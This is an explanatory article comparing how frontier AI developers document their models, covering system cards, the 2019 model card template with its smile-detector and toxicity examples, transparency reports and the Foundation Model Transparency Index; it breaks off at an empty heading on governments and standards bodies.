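# Standard templates and layered structure for documenting frontier AI models

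## What frontier model documents contain and why a common structure is proposed

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers usually publish a document about each model when they release it. The document covers the model and its training, the results of tests of its abilities and dangers, the safeguards around it, and the remaining risks. Each developer chooses its own sections, their order and the terms in which it reports results, so researchers, industry bodies and governments have proposed common formats, including the 2019 model card.

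### Model cards, system cards and technical reports

"Model card" is one of three names for these documents. Researchers proposed the model card in 2019 as a short structured document that a developer releases with a trained model. Google still uses the name. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, keeps an index page called *Model cards* that links to more than fifty of them, for chatbots, music generators and robot controllers. The page describes the cards as simple overviews of how the laboratory designed and evaluated each model.

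A system card is the longer document that a frontier developer publishes at release on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this term. A system card can cover the product and the company around the trained model as well as the model itself. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on OpenAI's controls on its own staff's use of the model, and it also covers the company's monitoring of the model's work for customers.

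A technical report is closer to an academic paper. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) explains that the lab's technical reports cover capabilities, limitations and scores on benchmarks (standard tests run on many models), while its model cards hold the essentials. The card refers readers to the technical report for more on the Gemini 2.5 series.

People use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely. In February 2026 Anthropic corrected a stray "model card" to "system card" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, but its developer website lists the same document under "Model cards". Some models have no card of their own. *Canonical Provider Documentation*, an index of official documents by model from the software vendor Ask Sage, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini under the card of its parent model, GPT-5. For GPT-4.1 Mini it lists only the launch announcement,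 with a note that no formal card exists.

Readers want different things from these documents. A buyer, or a downstream provider (a company that builds someone else's model into its own product), wants to know whether the model suits a particular job, and an average can mislead here. On its Transparency Hub, where it publishes short summaries of its cards, Anthropic (2026) reports a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the emails or web pages a model reads. Attackers with fifteen tries succeeded against the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 in 7.1% of cases overall. The rate was 0.2% in coding tasks and 24.4% in tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen. A company that plans to let the model click through web forms needs the 24.4% figure. Google had such readers in mind when it expanded its cards in late 2025. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025),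 Google DeepMind said it hoped that more information on training data, distribution and intended uses would help developers build on the model.

Researchers need to know how a reported number was produced. OpenAI's section on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse) gives a margin of error for each score and explains that half of the attack prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Without that detail, an outsider could not judge whether a high score showed general resistance or only resistance to an attacker Astra had been trained against.

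A regulator wants to know which danger thresholds a company believes its model has crossed, and on what grounds. OpenAI places Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that, under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the model has abilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons but not to making new ones. Each company wrote its own thresholds, so a regulator has no common scale for comparing the two models.

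Members of the public may have a simpler question, such as whether a chatbot is suitable for a fifteen-year-old. OpenAI tests Astra on six categories of risk to users under 18, including eating disorders and emotional reliance. But a parent has to find the results in a very long document and then interpret a score on deliberately difficult cases. OpenAI warns that this score does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

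Long model cards help some of these readers and hinder others. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called Anthropic's cards "giant doorstops" but, after reading two of them, found OpenAI's shorter card for GPT-5.5 "stingy".

### Three developers' documents side by side

The table below compares Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026, with the layout Google has used this year. Google's entries come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and its August card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*. Google's index lists the latest update for its newest flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, as 13 October 2026. Anthropic has also issued a card for the smaller Haiku 5.5 since it released Opus 5.5.

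| | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind: Gemini cards of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of document | System card | System card | Model card |
| Date | 22 September 2026 | 3 September 2026, with changes on 9, 22 and 29 September | February 2026 (3.1 Pro); 13 August 2026 (3.7 Flash) |
| Extent | At least eight numbered sections | One web page of roughly 250,000 characters | An overview, with some entries that refer the reader to an earlier model's card |
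| Main headings or subjects, in order | Executive Summary, which takes up Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations, cyber evaluations, safeguards and harmlessness, and agentic safety; capabilities are in section 8 | Safety Overview; Model Data and Training; Internal Deployment of Astra; Model Safety; Robustness; later, Alignment; appendices on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and on an agent product called dots | Model Information (first heading of 3.1 Pro); Training Data Processing; Implementation and Sustainability; Distribution (3.7 Flash) |

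No heading in the table appears in all three columns, and headings vary even more across the wider field, where one count of section names in model documentation reached 947. Training data comes closest to being a shared topic. OpenAI gives it a main section, Google a heading on processing, and Anthropic an entry in the summary on its Transparency Hub. The contents of these sections differ more than their labels. OpenAI writes that it trained Astra on diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Anthropic lists the kinds of sources it used for Opus 5.5: public online material, public and private datasets, user data, and synthetic data generated by other models. In the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, Google refers the reader to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

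Headings also change within one company. A little over four months before Astra, the contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) opened with Introduction, Model Data and Training, Safety, and Robustness Evaluations. Only Model Data and Training stayed the same. Some of the other changes are just renaming, but Internal Deployment of Astra reflects a real change in what is being documented. OpenAI explains there that its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model with Astra's abilities even inside the company, and that OpenAI tightened its controls after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

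### Templates and the four conditions of comparability

A template is a fixed set of sections or fields that developers are meant to fill in for every model they document. A field is one item in the template, together with a definition of what the developer must enter. The label "training data", for instance, becomes a usable field once the template specifies that the developer must list each type of source and the last date of collection.

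Completeness is the share of a template's fields that a document fills in. It is easy to count but doesn't measure the quality of the entries. Google's entries for the software and hardware behind Gemini 3.7 Flash would both count as complete, though each refers the reader to another card. The entry under "Model architecture and training methodology" in Anthropic's summary of Opus 5.5 would also count as complete, though it mentions pretraining and post-training but nothing about the architecture.

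Some documents are layered, with different levels for different readers or for readers with different access rights. OpenAI's card has a separate short version, the *Safety overview*, and Anthropic's full cards also have summaries.

Comparable documents are harder to produce than complete ones. Two documents are comparable on an item only if both report it, define and measure it the same way, and name the exact model version. Each of these conditions fails in some current documents.

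Readers can compare two models on a topic only if the documents for both models cover it. Anthropic's summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5 includes results on political even-handedness and honesty, while the same part of its Haiku 5.5 summary covers election integrity and agentic safety. The full cards are longer, but someone who reads only the summaries cannot compare the two models on even-handedness, even though both summaries use the same headings.

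Scores must also share a definition to be comparable. OpenAI scores Astra on difficult conversations by its "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which neither the answer nor any action broke OpenAI's policies. A model can score well on this without refusing, by giving a harmless partial answer. In its static jailbreak test, OpenAI instead counts the attacks in which the model refused to give unsafe help. Anthropic uses a "harmless response rate" in some tests and a refusal rate in others. A sales presentation could describe all of these as "handles harmful requests safely". Benchmark names must be exact too. Anthropic had to go back through its Opus 4.6 card and change every "OSWorld", a 2024 test of computer use, to "OSWorld-Verified", a revised edition with its own scores.

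Measurement covers everything about how the developer ran the test. Anthropic put the same paired political requests to Sonnet 5.5 in two settings and counted how often it acknowledged other points of view. It did so 41.4% of the time through the bare programming interface and 60.2% of the time on the claude.ai website, where a standing instruction asks for even-handedness. Set-up errors can also affect results. On 22 September OpenAI replaced Astra's published values on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

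Finally, scores may not be comparable if they come from different versions of a model. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions and may differ from the figures it published at launch. Scores for "GPT-5.6 Sol" in two OpenAI cards may therefore belong to slightly different models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards, so a score for one may not hold for the other.

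Scores alone show readers little about how a model was tested. In an invented example, developers A and B run the same 200 harmful requests, count refusals in the same way, name the exact version tested and report 95%. Developer A tested the model alone, and it refused 190 requests. Developer B tested its finished product, in which the model refused 180 requests and a separate filter stopped 10 of the other 20 answers. The two results match in item, definition and version but not in measurement, because only B's included a filter. A customer who licenses B's model without the filter would get 20 harmful answers to these requests, twice as many as A's customer. Developers do test in both ways. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks on Astra without system-level safeguards, but ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group switched on.

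### What supporters and critics expect

Supporters of a common structure expect it to make documents easier to compare and omissions easier to notice. OpenAI cautions that scores from its earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with Astra's unless they appear in the same table, and buyers can expect even less consistency across three companies' documents. At present, a reader who finds a section on internal deployment in OpenAI's card and none in a competitor's cannot tell whether the competitor had nothing to report, preferred not to report it, or put it under another name. If every company used the same list of fields, readers would notice an empty one and could ask why.

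Critics expect a standard template to encourage box-ticking, with developers filling in fields but giving readers little to judge by. They also expect it to be too rigid, because frontier developers drop tests quickly. OpenAI retired two of its older prompt-injection evaluations because recent models score near the maximum, and Astra reached 99.99% on another set, which tests whether users can override a developer's instructions. A template with fixed fields for those tests would soon collect nearly identical scores from every developer. A template written a few years ago might also have had no place for the material in "Internal Deployment of Astra."

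Much of the disagreement is about how strictly a template should define its fields. A shared heading ensures only that two companies write about the same subject. To make their results comparable, the template must also specify definitions, measurement methods and how versions are named, but a more specific template goes out of date sooner.

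## A fixed list of sections: the 2019 model card

The 2019 model card is one of the looser templates. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) lists nine sections for a developer to fill in when releasing a trained model, with suggested prompts under most of them. The paper is usually dated 2019 because Mitchell and colleagues, eight of them at Google, presented it at a conference that January. They were responding to errors in commercial systems that were discovered only after people started using them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made far more errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues wanted every released model to come with a one- or two-page record that included test results for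 different groups of people.

### The nine sections

A card opens with a Model Details section, which states who developed the model and when, its version and type, how the developer trained it, the licence, and an address for questions. The developer's name helps readers spot conflicts of interest, and the version number lets an engineer match a known bug to the right release.

The Intended Use section covers the uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses it rules out. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of ruling uses out from warning labels on food and toys. One of their sample entries is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). The section is mostly for organisations deciding whether to adopt a model and software developers who want to build on it.

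The Factors section lists the groups of people, equipment (such as cameras) and conditions (such as lighting) that might change how well the model works. The developer first lists every factor that could matter ("relevant factors") and then the ones it tested ("evaluation factors"). Policymakers and outside researchers can easily see the gaps in testing, which are the factors that appear only in the first list.

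Under Metrics, the developer states its performance measures and why it chose them, any decision threshold (the score above which the model answers "yes"), and how it estimated the uncertainty in the results. The choice of measure can favour one side. The operator of a surveillance system wants few missed detections, while the people under surveillance want few false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the developer report both kinds of error and say which it prioritised.

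The Evaluation Data section lists the test sets, the reasons for choosing them and any preparation of the data. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends including public datasets so that other people can run the same tests. The Training Data section should ideally contain the same detail, to help readers guess what biases the model has picked up.

The Quantitative Analyses section gives the results, first for each factor alone ("unitary") and then for combinations of factors ("intersectional"). Mitchell and colleagues explain why combinations are needed with a failed 1976 lawsuit, in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others claimed that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so Black women could get neither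 job. Separate figures for women and for Black workers would not have shown this.

Ethical Considerations has five prompts, which cover sensitive data, decisions that affect human life or health, steps the developer took to reduce risks, the remaining risks and who would bear them, and especially fraught uses. Caveats and Recommendations covers any other concerns, such as groups missing from the test data. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" suggests that people affected by a model could use its card to seek a remedy, and these two sections would probably matter most to them.

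### A worked card: the smile detector

One of the paper's two example cards documents a small image model that detects whether a person in a photo is smiling. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built it in 2018 from a face recognition network. The card lists intended uses such as adding cartoon smiles to photos, describing pictures to blind people and finding smiling photos in a collection. It lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use, because the people who labelled the photos judged appearance and not feelings.

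The card lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as relevant factors. It gives test results only for gender and age, because no public set of smiling photos had labels for the others. The test used CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos, in which annotators had marked each face as male or female and as young or old by looking at it.

The card has four error rates:

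- The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling.
- The false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses.
- The false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" answers that are wrong.
- The false omission rate is the share of its "not smiling" answers that are wrong.

At a decision threshold of 0.5, all four error rates lie between 0.04 and 0.14. Mitchell and colleagues then chart each rate for men and women, for younger and older people, and for the four combinations. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate than women, so the model misses more of their smiles. Older men have a much higher false discovery rate than the other groups, so the model often labels an older man as smiling when he isn't. The paper concludes that the model may not suit a diverse audience, and that further training on photos of older men might help.

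The result for older men needs careful reading because a false discovery rate also depends on how often a group smiles. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model misses 10% of smiles and wrongly reports a smile on 10% of unsmiling faces in every group. In 1,000 photos of younger women, 700 of them smiling, it gives 630 correct "smiling" answers and 30 wrong ones, a false discovery rate of about 5%. In 1,000 photos of older men, 300 of them smiling, it gives 270 correct answers and 70 wrong ones, a rate of about 21%. The model misreads 10% of faces in both groups, but its "smiling" answers are more than four times as likely to be wrong for older men. A reader can check for this effect because the card reports all four rates.

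Other entries on the card are thin. The Training Data entry names only the training portion of CelebA and omits the breakdown by group that the template sets as a minimum. Under Ethical Considerations, the card states that the faces belong to celebrities and that no new information about them was inferred. It leaves the prompts on mitigations, harms and fraught uses unanswered.

### The same classifier on real comments

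The second example card covers a classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit, that scores online comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion. Mitchell and colleagues charted version 1 beside version 5 to show how much a model can change between releases. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, published exact figures for version 1 and the later version 6 of the classifier. They used 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, built around 50 identity words. One of their measures is the chance that the classifier rates a random harmless sentence with a given identity word as less toxic than a random toxic sentence without that word. A perfect classifier scores 1.0, and random guessing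 gives 0.5.

| Identity word | Version 1 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| heterosexual | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| straight | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Version 1 did worse than chance on "homosexual", usually rating a harmless sentence with that word as more toxic than a truly toxic sentence. Version 6 looks far better on these artificial sentences. But when Borkan and colleagues tested both versions on a large set of real comments with human labels, they found more bias than in the artificial sentences and much less change between versions. Most of the improvement was in comments under 100 characters, where the bias had been worst and where Jigsaw had concentrated its fix. Mitchell and colleagues had warned of this limit in the card's Caveats section, which says that artificial sentences cover only a small set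 of very specific comments.

The Metrics entry on that card was pinned AUC, which measures how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments for one group against a background of other groups. By March 2019, the team that devised the metric had shown in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) that it can overstate or understate bias when some groups have a larger share of toxic comments than others. The example card avoids this problem because its artificial test set has the same share for every group, but real comments differ. In Jigsaw's data, 28% of comments mentioning homosexual people were toxic, against 8% overall. A developer who copied the metric from the example card and ran it on real comments could have filled in the Metrics field correctly and still misled readers.

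### Loose by design

Mitchell and colleagues describe their list of nine sections as neither complete nor exhaustive, and developers may tailor it to the model and its readers. Developers need not reveal proprietary training techniques under Model Details. If the training data are proprietary or covered by a non-disclosure agreement, they can give basic figures on how groups are represented instead of full details. The toxicity card relies on this exemption, describing the data only as proprietary and as including comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*.

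This freedom let companies and university groups use one template for many types of model. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged the drawback that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, and also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing.

Model cards were also meant to help buyers compare models, which the loose format makes difficult. The template has a place for the exact model version and prompts developers to explain their tests, but each developer chooses its own measures and datasets. Two toxicity classifiers could therefore both have complete cards with no results that can be compared directly.

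The exemption for training data has probably had the largest effect. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), which rates how much of a model its developer has released, lists the model card among the documents needed for a full release. It also criticizes the cards and technical reports of many openly released models for giving limited information about where the training data came from and how the developer treated it.

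### Where the list breaks down for general-purpose models

The 2019 template works best for a model that does a single task. Three of its nine sections are harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, the EU AI Act's term for a model that can do many tasks and be built into many products.

The Intended Use section is designed for developers who know what people will do with their model. The smile detector's makers could name a few uses and rule out one. Downstream providers choose most uses of a general-purpose model after its release. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define uses as broadly as they like, so "assisting users with text" would be a valid entry, but it wouldn't help a hospital decide whether to use the model for patient letters. The EU's Model Documentation Form also has a field for the kinds of AI system the model can go into.

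"Model Cards for Model Reporting" tells developers to pick the groups in the Factors section by looking at where people will use the model, so the list of factors has no natural end when the uses are open-ended. The smile detector has four combinations of gender and age. Adding the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, would make 24. Testing a chatbot on those 24 groups across 20 kinds of task and 30 languages would make 14,400 combinations, or 1.44 million test cases at 100 each. Breaking results down is still worthwhile, as the gap between coding and computer use in Anthropic's prompt-injection results for Haiku 5.5 shows. But the 2019 template gives developers little help in choosing which of thousands of possible breakdowns to publish.

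The Metrics section is designed for a single set of measures. Error rates suit the smile detector because every photo has a right answer, but a request for advice may have many acceptable answers and several kinds of bad one. A system card also reports many tests, each with its own measure and data. The 2019 layout puts measures in the fourth section, test data in the fifth and results in the seventh, so a reader would have to match up three long lists. Frontier developers sensibly keep each test's method and result together.

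The word "threshold" now has a second meaning. For the smile detector, it is the score needed for a "yes". OpenAI and Anthropic also use it for a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards, and the 2019 list has no field for that level.

The template has no proper place for some risks. A developer could mention cyberattacks or biological weapons under the ethics prompt on risks and harms, but that prompt doesn't require testing whether the model can help with them. The prompt on mitigations covers steps taken during development, but not the filters, customer monitoring and controls on staff that take up much of OpenAI's card for Astra. The list also has no field for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or extra training. This omission matters little for a smile detector, but a half-hearted test can make a frontier model look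 safe.

The card also has no section explaining the decision to release the model. Mitchell and colleagues intended a card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks, but a regulator reading the card would see the outcome of that review but not its reasoning.

*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) reproduces twelve requirements that other researchers had drawn from drafts of the AI Act for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. They cover, among other things, the computing power used in training, the energy used in training, and documents that help downstream providers comply with the law. The 2019 template also has no field for any of these three.

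### Descendants of the template

The template's best-known descendant is probably Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, which has an accompanying 2022 guidebook that Mitchell co-wrote. It divides intended use into direct and downstream use, merges much of the old ethics and caveats material into "Bias, Risks, and Limitations", and adds sections on environmental impact and getting started with the model. It also assigns the writing to three roles. A developer covers the training and technical details, a "sociotechnic" such as a lawyer or ethicist covers bias and risks, and a project organiser covers the basic details and uses.

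The parts closest to today's safety testing are optional. Developers can use a free-text "Societal Impact Assessment" to explain whether the model is safe for children and whether anyone has tested it for violent content or non-consensual intimate images. Hugging Face also acknowledges that evaluation results should ideally be broken down by group but that people mostly use the section for overall benchmark scores. That loses much of what Mitchell and colleagues set out to achieve. The company's online course departs further from the original paper, as its *Building a model card* credits the paper but has only seven sections, none for factors or metrics.

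Software tools have made model cards easier to produce. Google announced a Model Card Toolkit in 2020, and Hugging Face offers a card creator that requires no programming and lets a team divide up the sections.

Other researchers have changed the list of sections. Brajovic and colleagues move the data sections into a separate card and add a use-case card for the start of a project and an operation card for the period after launch. Their cards cover a whole AI application, so they suit a factory's inspection system better than a model that thousands of companies will build on.

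*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) reworks only the ethics section. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord move its five prompts into a new section called "Risk Environment and Risk Management". They also add a section on trustworthiness, with prompts on reliability, safety and security, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability, which they drew from guidelines by an EU expert group, the OECD and the US standards agency NIST.

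Two of their questions fill gaps: what the developer has done to prevent abuse by malicious actors, and who is liable if the model causes harm. But a developer could answer the first with a sentence about its usage policy, because the template requires no test and sets no level of risk at which the developer must act. The authors consider a full risk assessment beyond the scope of a model card, though they suggest the card could record that one exists. Their paper has no completed example and was partly funded by a company called ModelCard.ai.

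## Who writes the template: researchers, industry bodies and governments

A company that picks its own fields can leave out subjects it would rather avoid, and the effect is visible in what companies already publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 companies. Twelve had published tests of what their main model could do, but only four had tested its risks before release and published the results when they released it. Good capability scores help sell a model, while Wan and colleagues point out that published risks could help somebody sue.

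University researchers, industry associations, standards bodies and governments have all drafted standard lists of questions. The lists differ most in how precise the questions are and in whether anyone checks the answers.

### Transparency reports, borrowed from social media

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) proposed that developers regularly publish a report with the same fields for every company. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, much the same as a general-purpose AI model.

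The idea came from social media. In 2010 Google began to publish the requests it received from governments to remove content or hand over information. It reported over 1,200 from 36 jurisdictions. Brazil made 398 requests, covering more than 19,000 items, and Google complied with 68 of the requests. Many more companies followed after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published such reports, up from 6 in 2012.

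Outside pressure improved the reports. Twitter, for example, revised its own after two research groups published a toolkit of good practice. But each platform still decided what to count and how, so readers could rarely compare one platform's report with another's. Reporting also depended on the platforms' goodwill. New voluntary reporting has fallen steeply since 2021, and X (formerly Twitter) stopped updating its transparency pages.

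The EU's Digital Services Act took some of these choices away from the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must now report twice a year, including on how many content moderators they have for each language. In the first round, X disclosed more than 2,000 moderators whose main language was English and at most two each for Dutch, Polish, Italian and several others. X probably would not have published those figures voluntarily.

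Bommasani and colleagues drew six principles from this history. The better social media reports already follow the first three, but most reports do not follow the other three.

- Centralisation: the company puts the information in one document, in a place where readers can expect to find it.
- Structure: the report answers specific questions under set headings. Social media reports usually have four, for government requests for information, government requests for removal, intellectual property, and enforcement of the platform's own rules.
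- Contextualisation: the company explains what a reader needs in order to interpret an entry, such as what it counts as a "user".
- Independent specification: somebody other than the company decides what the report must include.
- Standardisation: every company uses the same fields and layout, so that a reader can set two reports side by side or combine twenty.
- Methodology: the company states how it worked out each figure. Two platforms with the same audience can report different totals if they remove duplicate accounts differently.

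The proposal meets four of these by giving every developer the same 100 fields, taken from an existing index. Context and methodology still depend on how the developer writes each entry. When Google launched its first Gemini model, it compared the model with GPT-4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but gave Gemini 32 worked examples and a prompt to reason step by step, while GPT-4 got five examples. Both scores would have fit in a shared field for "capabilities evaluation".

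Developers may decline to answer because of cost, legal risk or competition. Bommasani and colleagues want them to keep the field in the report and explain why it is empty. OpenAI had done something similar for GPT-4 in 2023, when it said it was withholding the model's size and training data for competitive and safety reasons.

The transparency report differs from the 2019 model card mainly in its narrower questions. Meta's card for Llama 2 had most of the 2019 headings but skipped several of the questions under them. The transparency report replaces a broad heading such as "Training Data" with separate fields for size, sources, licences and so on, and a reader can mark each field as answered or not.

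### One report, nine developers

No company in 2023 disclosed enough to fill a report, so Bommasani and colleagues assembled a sample report from nine developers' disclosures, choosing one good example for each field. They could fill 82 of the 100 fields. They found no example in the industry for the other 18, including several on data workers' conditions and on how many people use a model.

The sample shows that even a field written by an independent author can leave a lot unsettled. Under "Development duration", the entry for Llama 2 is "3.3M hours". That is about 377 years, so it must be the combined running time of many processors, not calendar time, but the entry doesn't explain this. Another developer could have answered "five months", and the two answers would not be comparable. Bommasani and colleagues note that the entry needs more context about which parts of development Meta had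 counted.

The next entries give Llama 2's energy use as 1 × 10⁹ mWh and its carbon emissions as 539 tonnes. If the "m" stands for milli, the energy is one megawatt-hour, about a month's electricity for an American household. If it stands for mega, the energy is nearly a quarter of the electricity the United States generates in a year. Neither fits 539 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The figure was probably meant to be a billion watt-hours, which would give about half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a normal rate for electricity made largely from fossil fuels. A template field with a fixed unit would have prevented the confusion.

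### How the Transparency Index gives a score

The 100 fields came from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which scored companies on what they disclosed about their flagship models. The first edition sorted these indicators into three domains and 23 subdomains. The upstream domain has 32 indicators on what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. The model domain has 33 on matters such as size, abilities and risks. The downstream domain has 35 on distribution, usage rules and effects on society.

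Each indicator has a short definition and notes on what would satisfy it. A company gets one point or none on each, for a total score out of 100. In the 2025 edition, a company therefore earned as much for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 companies did, as for disclosing the energy used in training. Two companies with the same total may have disclosed quite different things. OpenAI and Anthropic finished in the middle of the 2025 table, each with at most 3 of the 34 upstream points.

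For the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the researchers searched public documents themselves and sent the scores to the ten companies, eight of which contested some of them. In 2024 they asked the companies to file reports against the indicators, and 14 did. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), reports that the companies could then rebut their scores, in a process that lasted three months. On average, each company disclosed previously unpublished information on about 16 indicators.

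In 2025 the team contacted 23 companies, and only seven agreed to file reports. Those seven had four weeks, with extensions of up to two weeks. The researchers compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public material. They also ran an AI agent over the same sources. For five of the six companies, the agent found relevant material that people had missed on more indicators than the other way round. Because the agent also returned irrelevant material, the researchers reviewed everything it found.

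Two members of the team then scored each company on each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company had a week to give a first response. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their entries on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised the average score by 9.71 points. That is almost a quarter of the final average, so a company's score partly reflects how much effort it put into responding to the researchers.

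The team scores whether a company has disclosed something but cannot check most of what is disclosed. A developer that misreported its energy use would still get the point. The researchers are also not fully independent of the industry. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the team had finalised the scores before then, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

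### Why the three averages don't form a trend

| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the information | Average score | Highest score | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The research team | 37 | 54 | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the team for the other six | 40.69 | 95 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |

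The rise and subsequent fall in the third-to-last column may not reflect changes in openness alone. The rise is easier to interpret because the indicators stayed the same, though much of the gain came from letting companies disclose new facts in their reports. The fall from 58 to 40 is between scores on two different tests. *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes the same caveat.

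Wan and colleagues deliberately made several indicators harder to satisfy. For example, a company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. It must now list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. The researchers also added subjects that had become important since 2023, such as training data generated by other models.

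Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to file a report fell from 74% to 30%. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while IBM and the enterprise software company Writer gained under the same new indicators. However, Mistral had stopped filing its own report, which probably explains part of its fall.

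Comparisons are safest within one edition. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025. These rankings are still meaningful after the questions change, because each edition scores every company on the same questions, but a 17-point difference between two editions' averages does not mean much.

Even within an edition, two companies can earn the same point with answers that aren't comparable. In 2025 only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build. IBM estimated $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for trial runs to choose settings, the final pre-training run, and post-training. Writer estimated $7–8 million, including $6 million for computing and about $1.5 million for research and development. Wan and colleagues infer that IBM spent 40% of its money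 on data and Writer spent none. But Writer didn't mention data, so its data costs may be under another heading or missing altogether, which a field listing the cost categories would have made clear.

### Guidance from the industry

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, publishes short papers called issue briefs. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* notes that current evaluations "differ substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology" and offers a first classification of the tests that developers run before release. Another brief, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, draws on interviews and workshops with safety experts at the member companies and covers how to design, run, interpret and disclose a test.

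These briefs have an advantage over university work because the people consulted have run the tests on unreleased models and know where disclosure could do harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sorts the results of biological safety tests into what a company should make public, share only with trusted experts, or keep to itself.

But the Frontier Model Forum has not turned this knowledge into a template. Its *Publications* page lists six issue briefs from 2026, the latest dated 31 July, on subjects including AI agents, incident reporting and tests in several languages. None sets out a common format for system cards. The Forum's briefs describe practices that member companies can choose whether to follow. Detailed rules for reporting a chemical or biological test come from a separate checklist.

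Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups. In October 2023 it published guidance on deploying foundation models safely, with recommendations that depend on how capable the model is and how the developer releases it. The variation is useful because a small open model and a frontier chatbot raise different problems, but two developers who follow the guidance correctly may publish different things. The guidance is voluntary, and no outside body checks whether developers follow it.

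In June 2026 OpenAI proposed comparable transparency reports in a blueprint for US federal policy. The blueprint has no legal force, and its effect would depend on which fields lawmakers chose. In the 2025 index, OpenAI earned 80% of the points on how it reduces its model's risks and 60% on the risks themselves, but none for computing power or basic information about the model. These scores suggest it might prefer a common report limited to safety testing, which would require it to disclose little more than it already does. A report that also covered model size and training compute would require it to publish information it has withheld since GPT-4.

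### Governments and standards bodies

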